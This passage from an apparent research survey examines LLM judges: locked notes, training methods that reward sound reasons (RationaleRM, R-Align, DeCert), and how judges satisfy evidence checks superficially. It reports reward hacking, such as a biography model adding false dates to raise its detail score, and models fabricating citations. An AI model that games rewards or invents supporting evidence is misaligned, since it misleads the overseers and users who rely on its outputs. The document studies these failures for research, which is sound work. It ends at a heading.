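Ties may explain part of the difference between 76–85% and 5–22%. A judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict, whatever the labels were. Locked notes could produce many ties because two similar summaries will often get the same total when every score is a whole number from 0 to 5.

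The ties were mostly correct. Two people each compared the summaries of 100 documents and called 94 and 92 of the pairs ties. With flipped labels, the structured prompt's ties fell to between 71 and 210 per 1,000, while the locked prompt's stayed between 823 and 923. When judges with locked notes picked a winner, the labels barely affected their choice. Mistral picked the first summary 93 times and the second 88 times without labels, and 90 and 85 times with "true" labels.

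Judges still changed some verdicts after the correction, even with their notes locked. With flipped labels, Gemma picked a winner in only 77 of 1,000 pairs before the correction, but 22% of its verdicts changed afterward. If both figures come from the same pairs, at least 143 ties must have become preferences.

The high rates for the ordinary prompt are hard to interpret. Mistral and Zephyr picked the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both with "true" labels and with flipped ones, so they weren't simply following the labels. Yet when the researchers corrected the flipped labels, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts, rejecting the summary it always picked when it saw the "true" labels from the start. Perhaps it treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The study has no control that repeats the original labels instead of correcting them, which would show how many verdicts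 change anyway.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested cues in the summaries themselves. They padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing the facts. The table gives the increase in the share of verdicts for the altered summary, in percentage points:

| Change to one summary | Ordinary prompt | Structured prompt | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added redundant text | 4 to 11 | 9 to 14 | 0 to 2 |
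| More confident tone | 4 to 11 | 8 to 14 | 0 to 2 |

The structured prompt did worst, even though its criteria included conciseness, which should have counted against the padding. Naming criteria may help a judge justify a superficial preference in respectable terms, such as by calling a long summary "complete". With added text, 48% to 70% of rationales under the structured prompt matched the cue in this way, compared with 15% to 26% under locked notes.

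This doesn't show that the lock itself made the difference, because the locked prompt also adds notes, quotations and scores. The structured prompt, as printed in the paper, only names the criteria and asks for a verdict with a short explanation. A fairer comparison would ask for notes, quotations and scores in both prompts and let only one judge revise its notes after choosing a winner.

Locking the notes also can't remove a bias they already contain. The judge sees the labels while it writes the notes, so it could describe the favoured summary more generously from the start. If a developer knows that a label affects the judge, hiding the label is simpler and safer. Locked notes would be more useful against bias from length and tone, which are harder to remove.

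The study covers only summaries and small models from 2023 and 2024, and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Its biggest gap is that it tests locked notes only on summaries of nearly equal quality, where a tie is usually right. A harder test would plant a serious error in one summary and attach the more favourable label to that summary. A tie would then mean that the judge had missed the error, even though the label had not swayed it.

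## Training judges on the quality of their reasons

Locked notes and other prompts leave the judge model unchanged. A developer who can train the judge can instead reward it for good reasons, so that it writes them without special instructions. Many developers still reward only the verdict. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), for example, a generative reward model first learns two styles of reasoning, then gets a positive reward when its verdict matches the human label and −1 when it doesn't, regardless of its reasons.

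### Why a correct verdict is a weak signal

Suppose the four assessments of the drug-trial summary are a judge's four attempts at the same item, and the right score is 2. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares such attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for the right score and 0 for a wrong one, B and D each have an advantage of +1, while A and C each have −1. Training therefore reinforces B's invented quotation, "halved hospital admissions", as strongly as D's genuine ones. If all four attempts had the right score, the judge would learn nothing from the item, however much the rationales differed.

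The same advantage applies to every token of an attempt. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this gives no direct guidance where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. Training this way also ignores any written explanation that came with the human label.

Guessing adds to the problem when there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that finds the deciding fault in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest picks the right winner in 80%, so a quarter of its rewards are for lucky guesses. The answer to a maths problem is much harder to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that models rarely reached a correct answer in maths through invalid reasoning. When models had to pick the better of two responses, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with reasons that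 didn't match those of human annotators. The share was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised judge.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues studied how a judge's reasons deteriorate under verdict-only training by having DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in them. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Vague complaints such as "the code has a logical error" also became more common. Their explanation is that careful checking takes effort but hardly raises the reward.

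Something similar can happen outside judging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only its final answers. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 tasks the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning, and on 17 tasks another model became less able to find an answer from the reasoning alone. Both properties reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Perhaps the model needed its reasoning only on those tasks. Similarly, a judge doesn't need its reasons if it can usually pick the winner from surface features.

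### Matching human reasons one by one

RationaleRM, the method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points and discards vague ones. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another model matches the judge's reasons to the human ones, and a reason too general to locate the problem gets no credit. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, so a broad remark can't count several times.

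The reward for the list is its average precision:

AP = Σ P@k · I(k) / |R_h|

Here I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match, and |R_h| is the number of human reasons. Suppose the annotators gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the same two matches came third and fourth in the list, AP would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.28.

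The program then multiplies AP by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Both factors are necessary, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

The reward for reasons also improved the verdicts. The table compares training with this reward to verdict-only training on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences, and JudgeBench, which has difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

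| Judge | RM-Bench: verdict only | With reasons | JudgeBench: verdict only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The judge recovered 25% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3 items before training, 21% after verdict-only training and 37% after training with reasons. On creative writing, which different annotators had assessed, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%. So on creative writing the new reward prevented a decline but barely improved on the untrained model.

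Average precision is unaffected by anything after the last match, so a judge can add guesses to the end of its list without lowering its reward, and the reward rises if one of them happens to match. Wang and colleagues limited the list to a fixed length, such as five reasons, when they tested judges, but not during training. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the unmatched reasons are true.

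One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the judge's reasons, compared with 62% after verdict-only training. This is probably partly because of how GPT-5 prepared the human reasons. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about problems, so simple praise from the judge had almost nothing to match in them.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole rationale

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. The judge gets 1 if its verdict is right and a second judge accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. The second judge identifies the deciding factors in a reference explanation and checks whether the rationale explicitly names them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the rationale is about tone, the second judge should reject it. It should also reject a vague remark that one response is more detailed.

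Few datasets come with written reasons, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged three annotators' comments into one explanation. Most of the other training data had only a label for the better response, so Gemini wrote an explanation of why that response was better. GPT-OSS-120B was the second judge during training because Gemini would have been too expensive.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on three sets of preference judgements. "Rejected" is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale Gemini rejected.

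| Training | HelpSteer3: accuracy | Rejected | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Rejected | PPE-Preference: accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its rationales clearly worse. The changes were small for Qwen3-8B, and on HelpSteer3 the share of its correct verdicts whose rationales Gemini rejected fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. R-Align reduced this share by about a quarter for the larger model on all three sets, but it was still nearly 30% on HelpSteer3.

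Because the reward is all or nothing, a rationale that misses one of several deciding factors can earn as little as an empty one. A more serious problem is that Gemini had to defend the label whether or not the label was right. It was instructed to explain how minor factors justified the choice if there was no material difference between the responses. On PPE-Preference, Gemini picks the labelled winner only 63% of the time when judging for itself, so more than a third of its reference explanations there must defend a choice it wouldn't have made. If training labels are wrong or arbitrary, a judge can learn from such references to invent plausible reasons for them.

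### Scoring reasons without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that needs human preferences but no human-written reasons. GPT-4o writes three assessments of each pair of responses, and Qwen3-8B writes five. The rationale in each assessment then gets three scores between 0 and 1.

**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from each other. A program links each conclusion to the claims it rests on. A model scores each claim for its evidence (g) and for whether it follows from its premises (ℓ), and the claim's own validity is g × ℓ. Its final validity is the lowest value among the claim itself and every claim it rests on, directly or indirectly. If assessment B's statement about the word "halved" scores 0.1, the conclusion that the summary is inaccurate can't score above 0.1, even though that conclusion is true.

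**Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that should decide the comparison. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these issues without seeing the rationale and rates their importance from 1 to 3. A model then matches each issue with at most one claim in the rationale, and no claim can be credited for two issues. Each match scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and this score is multiplied by the claim's validity.

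Suppose there are three issues with importance 3, 2 and 1, and the rationale contains only "more accurate and complete". Even if that remark is valid and counts as a partial match for the most important issue, coverage is 3 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.25. Without the one-to-one rule, the same remark might count as a partial match for all three.

**Decision support** measures whether the verified conclusions are enough for the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. In the simplest case, a verified conclusion on criterion k has the value d_k = 1 if it favours the chosen response, 0 if it is a tie and −1 if it favours the other. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the calculation assumes the worst, −1. With weights w_k, the score is

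(1 + Σ w_k d_k) / 2

Suppose a judge prefers the corrected drug-trial summary to the original and establishes only that it is more correct. The sum is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so decision support is 0.30. If the judge also establishes a tie on the other three criteria, decision support rises to 0.65. It reaches 1 only if the preferred summary wins on all four criteria.

This rule stops a judge from treating silence as evidence, but it works badly for some tasks. When one contradiction should decide the verdict, a rationale that identifies it and stops gets a low score, while one that finds the winner better in every respect gets full marks. The prompt even allows the judge to leave out criteria where the responses don't differ.

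The overall score is the geometric mean, the cube root of the product. With soundness 0.9, coverage 0.2 and decision support 0.5, it is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.45

The arithmetic mean is 0.53. If coverage were 0, the geometric mean would be 0 but the arithmetic mean would still be 0.47, so using the arithmetic mean could give a middling score to a rationale that missed every important issue.

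DeCert uses these scores to select training examples, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. The judge first learns to imitate the best assessments, then trains on pairs of assessments to make the better one more probable than the worse one. A correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When all eight verdicts are correct, Sun and colleagues pair the best rationale with the worst if their scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs are of this kind, and verdict-only training could learn nothing from them.

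One such pair concerns how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. The better response gave 6.62 hours. The other divided where it should have multiplied and got about five minutes. Both assessments picked the correct response, but one identified the conversion error and the other called the five-minute answer "factually correct". The first assessment scored 0.94 for soundness and 1 for coverage, and the second scored 0.23 and 0.50. Both had full decision support, and their overall scores were 0.98 and 0.49.

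Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 on RM-Bench with DeCert, compared with 73.5 with verdict-only training on data from the same source. On JudgeBench it scored 52.0, compared with 48.3. Llama 3.1 8B improved by similar amounts, from 63.3 to 67.0 on RM-Bench and from 39.1 to 42.6 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench scores count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders. They aren't comparable with RationaleRM's results, since another judge, RewardAnything-8B, scores 62.6 in the RationaleRM paper and 51.1 in the DeCert paper.

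The rationales improved too. Sun and colleagues compared them with human reasons and found that average precision rose from 0.206 before training to 0.221 after training without the all-correct pairs, and to 0.262 with them. DeCert had no access to those human reasons. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3% of the reasons. Unsupported claims that a response was more correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%, so generic reasons remained common.

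Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change a deciding issue. The share of rationales in which the assessment of that issue changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This resembles replacing the evidence in a faithfulness test, but it measures changes in the rationale, not the verdict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish what led the judge to its decision.

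### Whether all three scores are necessary

Sun and colleagues tested what each score detects by planting flaws in 2,000 assessments and counting how often the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
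| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

The three scores measure different things. Omitted issues are the hardest flaw to detect, and the combined scores fail to detect about a third of them. Adding only a true statement about a minor advantage of the losing response also lowered the geometric mean in 16.5% of cases. DeCert may therefore discourage some balanced rationales.

The choice of mean had a surprisingly large effect on training. Llama's accuracy on RM-Bench, counting a pair as correct only if it got both orders right, was 52.9% with the geometric mean, 46.7% with verdict-only training, and 43.0% with the arithmetic mean. Training with the arithmetic mean was therefore worse than ignoring the reasons. The two means differed by only 2 to 5 percentage points at detecting planted flaws, which hardly explains a gap of 10 points after training. Repeated training runs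 would show how much of that gap is chance.

### Using the judges to train other models

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). When the verdicts were correct, Gemini rejected 59% of RRM-32B's rationales and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. The model that got worse may have learned to exploit surface features that RRM-32B rewarded, though the two judges also differ in ways other than the quality of their rationales.

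Comparing judges that share a starting model is more informative. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 over eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and general ability. The table shows its average afterward.

| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align beats verdict-only training by about 2 points with either judge, but not on every skill. With the 8B judge, the model's instruction-following score fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

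Lai and colleagues also argue that sound reasons predict a judge's usefulness much better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of items with both a correct verdict and an accepted rationale correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' performance, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. These figures are based on very few judges. Among the six in the table, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81 respectively, so the low figure for accuracy seems to come mostly from RRM-32B's failure.

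RationaleRM's results support the same conclusion. A model scored 62.0% on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, when trained with a judge that had learned only from verdicts, and 69.1% when the judge had also learned from human reasons. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often include word limits and required elements, which a careless judge doesn't check. o3-mini made this mistake when it judged the adverts for Tips.

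Sun and colleagues haven't reported a similar test of DeCert, and better judgements don't guarantee a good result on one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates judgement quality and downstream utility separately, partly because a judge that gives every response in a group the same reward provides no signal to learn from.

### Relying on models to check the reasons

All three methods need a model to extract, match or verify reasons. Of these tasks, matching two short lists seems fairly easy. When Wang and colleagues used two models to measure how well judges matched human reasons, the results agreed closely (R² = 0.98), though both models could be making the same mistakes.

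Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on 53 rationales and got an F1 score of 0.90. GPT-OSS-120B, which did the checking in training, agreed with Gemini at 0.84 to 0.91, so its errors add to Gemini's.

Judging a rationale without a reference is much harder. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 rationales that people had labelled as correct or incorrect:

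| Checking model | No reference | Compared with the main human points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Without a reference, GPT-4o mini was less accurate than a coin toss, though the sample is small and newer models would probably do better. DeCert avoids asking a model one broad question about the whole rationale, but its coverage score depends on GPT-4o mini's list of important issues. In a test on 500 human-annotated items, that list had a recall of 0.29 and a precision of 0.32. The larger GPT-4o had almost the same recall. Some of the unmatched issues may be valid, but DeCert rewards agreement with GPT-4o mini more than agreement with people about which issues matter.

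A different problem is that Gemini both wrote R-Align's references and decided which rationales agreed with them. It rejected 5.6% of its own rationales for correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, the lowest rate of any judge. GPT-5's rate of 11.7% is better evidence that strong models converge on the same reasons, because GPT-5 comes from another developer. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 24.9% without extended reasoning and 29.5% with it, so capable models don't always converge. A judge trained against any of these checkers may also learn to satisfy the checker without reasoning better.

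### Whether human reasons are the right target

Human reasons are a sensible training target if people have examined the responses carefully and the judge has to predict their preferences. They also contain information that a label alone lacks, which may be why training on them improves verdicts as well as rationales. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that the judge's wording improved too. A judge rewarded for resembling human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while one rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633. The first judge also wrote "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

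But annotators don't write down every valid reason. If a judge finds a real error that they missed, RationaleRM gives it no credit, and R-Align may reject the whole rationale. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of poor alignment with human judgement, but some of the models' other reasons may have been just as good. Annotators also disagree with each other. Three of them assessed each of the 350 creative writing items, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 207 on which all three agreed.

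Sun and colleagues also note that a rationale can resemble a human one and still rest on unsupported claims. A developer could combine the approaches by giving credit for reasons that match human ones, checking any others against the item, and penalising only those that are false or irrelevant. None of the three methods does exactly this.

None of them rewards faithfulness either, so a judge could still pick a winner because of its label. Yu and colleagues show one way to reward a connection between reasons and answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token, have the model answer immediately, and measure how much the probability of its original answer differs from its probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is settled at the start, the reasoning scores near zero. Adding this reward and one for sufficiency improved both properties without lowering accuracy, but the tasks were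 puzzles and maths problems, not judging.

*AdaGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to judges that decide whether a text complies with a policy. Its reward compares the correctness of a judge's verdict with that of a paired counterfactual verdict, to credit reasoning that helped. Such rewards would need to be combined with a check that the reasons are true, because a false reason can determine a verdict as easily as a true one.

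## How a judge can satisfy an evidence requirement superficially

A judge that has to cite evidence to pass a filter or earn a reward can meet the requirement without justifying its verdict. Assessment C, for example, gives the drug-trial summary a 4 because "trial of 240 patients" matches the source, although the false claim about hospital admissions limits the score to a 2. The table compares C with three variations that also give a 4.

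| Problem | Reason for the 4 | Checks it passes | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real but irrelevant quotation (C itself) | The number of patients matches | Quotation matching, and the entailment check on the claim about patients | Testing whether the claims justify the verdict |
| Many trivial true claims | The summary describes a trial, the trial had patients, there were 240 of them, and so on | A minimum share of supported claims | Removing obvious and repeated claims before counting |
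| One-sided selection | The patients, the duration and the effect on symptoms all match | Citation precision and recall | Going through every claim in the summary |
| A citation added after the fact | The judge settles on a 4 from a general impression, then looks for something that matches | Quotation matching and the entailment check | Changing the cited evidence and running the judge again |

Adding trivial true claims can hide a failed verdict by raising the share of claims that pass. C makes one claim about the patients, which passes, and its verdict fails, so half of its claims pass. If the judge adds eight trivial true claims, nine out of ten pass, and a filter that requires 80% accepts the assessment. A developer can prevent this by reporting the verdict's result separately.

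One-sided selection is harder to catch because nothing in the rationale is false or irrelevant. The three matching facts are real evidence of accuracy, but the judge left out a fourth that does not match. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, describes a similar fault, in which a report can cite a real authority but omit a condition that limits it. The benchmark therefore tests whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim. A checker has to read the source to catch the judge's omission, because the rationale looks complete.

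Replacing the cited evidence can expose a citation added after the fact. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 4 and cites the fact that its patient count matches the source. If the summary is changed to say "trial of 420 patients", which contradicts the source, and the judge still gives it a 4, the match wasn't the reason for the score.

### When citations become the target

The presence of a quotation can be informative as long as nobody rewards it. Suppose that half of a judge's verdicts are supported, and that it quotes the item in 80% of those cases and in 30% of the others. Among its verdicts with a quotation, the share that are supported is

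0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 73%

Suppose 50% of a judge's verdicts are supported, and the share is higher among verdicts that include a quotation. If training then rewards quotations until the judge always includes one, the share among verdicts with quotations falls to 50%. The quotations may all be genuine, but their presence no longer helps to identify the supported verdicts. Looking for a quotation might also make the judge more careful, which would raise the 50%, but we can't tell by counting quotations whether this has happened.

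Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for a similar problem in models that answer questions. Twelve open models, some tuned and some not, answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine. With a plain prompt, an estimated 34% of the tuned models' answers contained a fabricated citation. The figure was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer and 74% when it asked for citations. (Without a late correction to the citation checks, the last figure is 57%, still the highest of the three.)

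Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations and did not check whether the sources existed. It ranked a tuned model's answer above an untuned one's in 86% of pairs, mainly because the tuned model cited more. The tuned model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the untuned one 0.09, so almost any score that rises with the number of citations would have favoured the tuned model.

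It is less clear whether rewards cause the fabrication. Most of the increase appeared after the models learned to imitate example answers, before the training stages that use preferences or rewards. An untuned model that Naboulsi added later, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and he adds that the models may simply have been following instructions.

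*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, because the model was trained with a reward. The model learned to write biographies, and detail was one of three components of its reward. Without monitoring, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. It learned to add exact dates, award years and names of institutions, many of them false, because each counted as another verifiable claim.

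Neither study trained a judge to cite evidence and then tested whether its citations still supported its verdicts. Methods such as RationaleRM reward the quality of a judge's reasons rather than the number of its citations, so they don't answer this question either. A direct test would train two copies of a judge, one with a bonus for each genuine quotation and one without, and have people check whether the quotations justify the verdicts. For now, the prediction that judges would learn to cite superficially is based on how other models behave.

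### Raising a score with trivial claims

Trivial claims were a known weakness of automatic fact-checking before these training experiments. Factual precision, a common measure, is the share of a text's claims that a source supports. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write biographies made up of obvious facts, such as that a footballer plays football, or of the same easy facts repeated in different words. They then scored the biographies with and without a filter, also called CORE.

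| Biographies | Factual precision | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, easily outscored Mistral's normal biographies by writing obvious facts. Writing obvious facts helped much less on medical questions, where Mistral's normal answers already scored 83.4% and its obvious ones scored 83.6%.

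The filter chooses which claims to count. It starts from a set H of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c the weight

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given H has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3. The filter selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. Ten paraphrases of one fact therefore count once, and claims that follow from H don't count. The weights draw on the same research on dull dialogue replies that inspired the measures of specificity.

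Jiang and colleagues also put errors into normal biographies and then padded them with filler. With enough filler, the faulty biographies scored higher on factual precision than the originals, but this never happened when the filter was applied. Because these texts were deliberately bad, the results show that the filter resists this kind of padding but don't show whether it ranks ordinary texts correctly.

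The filter would not catch C. Few trials have exactly 240 patients, so C's claim is surprising and gets a high weight, even though it is irrelevant to hospital admissions. The filter would also treat the biography model's invented dates as informative. A later fact-check could reject those dates because they are false, but it would not reject C's claim, which is true. DeCert's one-to-one matching suits judges better than the filter here because it gives credit for each deciding issue that a rationale addresses, however surprising the rationale's claims are.

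### Correct citations that didn't produce the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer without using the retrieved documents, then cite one that supports it.

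To test for this, they had Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, answer questions using five retrieved passages. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", added them to other documents without any context, and asked again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

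Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is how often the model cited documents that the researchers had altered, not the share of its ordinary citations that it added after writing the answer. A relevant document may also have influenced the new answer once it contained the right phrase. The experiment is better evidence that the model sometimes cites a document because the words match. It tested one model, in compressed form, and the researchers call for tests on others.

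Sadhu and colleagues' later work on legal authorities suggests the same, because models often kept their decision when the authority they had to apply changed, though keeping it was sometimes correct. Most newer studies instead examine whether a reader notices that a citation is too weak for the claim.

Wallat and colleagues also describe an answer about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. Its five citations are all for the story's title, which was in the question, and the fact that it is a novel. The length of the coma, the only thing the user asked about, has no citation. If all five documents support what they are cited for, citation precision is 100%.

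### Whether a second judge would notice

A second judge could in principle see that C's quotation has nothing to do with hospital admissions. In the studies below, models see citations or records that someone else supplied. None has a second judge assess the citations in another judge's rationale, so applying their findings to second judges is an inference.

The closest evidence comes from *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has a benchmark of 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same real and relevant passage, but one is slightly stronger than the passage supports. For example, a passage gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for how many people an Ebola patient typically infects, and the overstated claim gives the number as 2.0.

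Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each claim as fully supported, partially supported or not supported. In 47.2% of cases, they failed to rate the accurate claim above the overstated one. When the prompt asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. When irrelevant criteria replaced this question, the rate was 50.9%, so longer instructions alone did not help.

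The 47.2% includes ties, which are likely when a judge has only a few labels to choose from. The researchers also looked for passages that were easy to overstate, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary citations. C's leap from one correct detail to the word "accurate" is more obvious, and a second judge might notice it more often. Still, the results suggest asking the second judge whether the evidence justifies the score under the rubric, not just whether it supports the claim.

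Fabricated references can also sway a judge's choice between answers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges 500 pairs of answers in which only the wrong answer had scholarly references, all of them invented. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer. The last column shows the results after each judge reviewed its own choice for bias.

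| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about citations | Reviewing its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The results don't include the same answers without references, so they can't show how much of the error came from the citations. The benefit of the warning is also hard to interpret. The answer with references was always wrong, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would include correct answers with genuine references.

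The judge's review of its own choice often failed. In these cases, the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A second judge might similarly identify a weak citation but still pass the rationale, unless its instructions list weak citations as a reason for failure.

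### Citations that mislead in both directions

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, each with a real or fabricated citation. The models responded to the claims and did not judge other texts. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the rate of wrong responses by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The cited journal's prestige made almost no difference.

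The models do not seem to have simply trusted citations, since that should have made them more likely to accept a true claim that had one. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rate of three models by 7 to 14 points and raised that of three others by up to 5 points. A citation may therefore make some models more likely to reject a claim. A second judge with this tendency could reject a sound rationale because of its citation, as well as accept a poor one.

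Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. But Khurana and colleagues had no matching sources for general knowledge, so they took real citations from other subjects. Part of the effect may therefore come from irrelevant citations.

### What judges notice in a list of references

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined how citations relate to preferences between two answers to a scientific question. They used 12,249 comparisons from one dataset, SciArena, and 169 from another, ResearchQA. Human annotators could open the cited sources, while the four LLM judges, all open models, saw only the answers. The researchers controlled for the length and content of the answers and measured how varied the sources were by

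−Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to one source score 0, and one citation to each of four sources scores 2.

On SciArena, people preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. An answer's chance of winning was 1.8 points higher for each standard deviation of added variety and 3.5 points lower for each standard deviation of added citations. The LLM judges favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points for the same increase, but none clearly preferred more citations. Skywork, a model trained to judge, was 12.8 points less likely to pick the answer with more citations. So a judge doesn't necessarily favour an answer with more citations, but one that rewards variety may still favour an answer that cites many sources superficially. These are correlations and may partly reflect other qualities of the answers.

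On ResearchQA, people also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list. The judges applied no comparable penalty, although they could have found the mismatch without opening any source.

Hou and colleagues then corrupted the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing the answer's text. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered all four judges' preference for that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links between genuine titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, a significant effect for only two of the judges. The judges thus reacted much more to references that looked wrong than to references with the wrong links.

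The judges also penalised incorrect past years more than future years, although a future year is plainly impossible. Perhaps the past years made the sources look out of date, since other judges have preferred texts labelled as newer. The judges were not simply checking whether the references were valid. C's quotation looks normal, so a second judge that relies on appearance would have no reason to object to it.

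### Trusting a record over the texts

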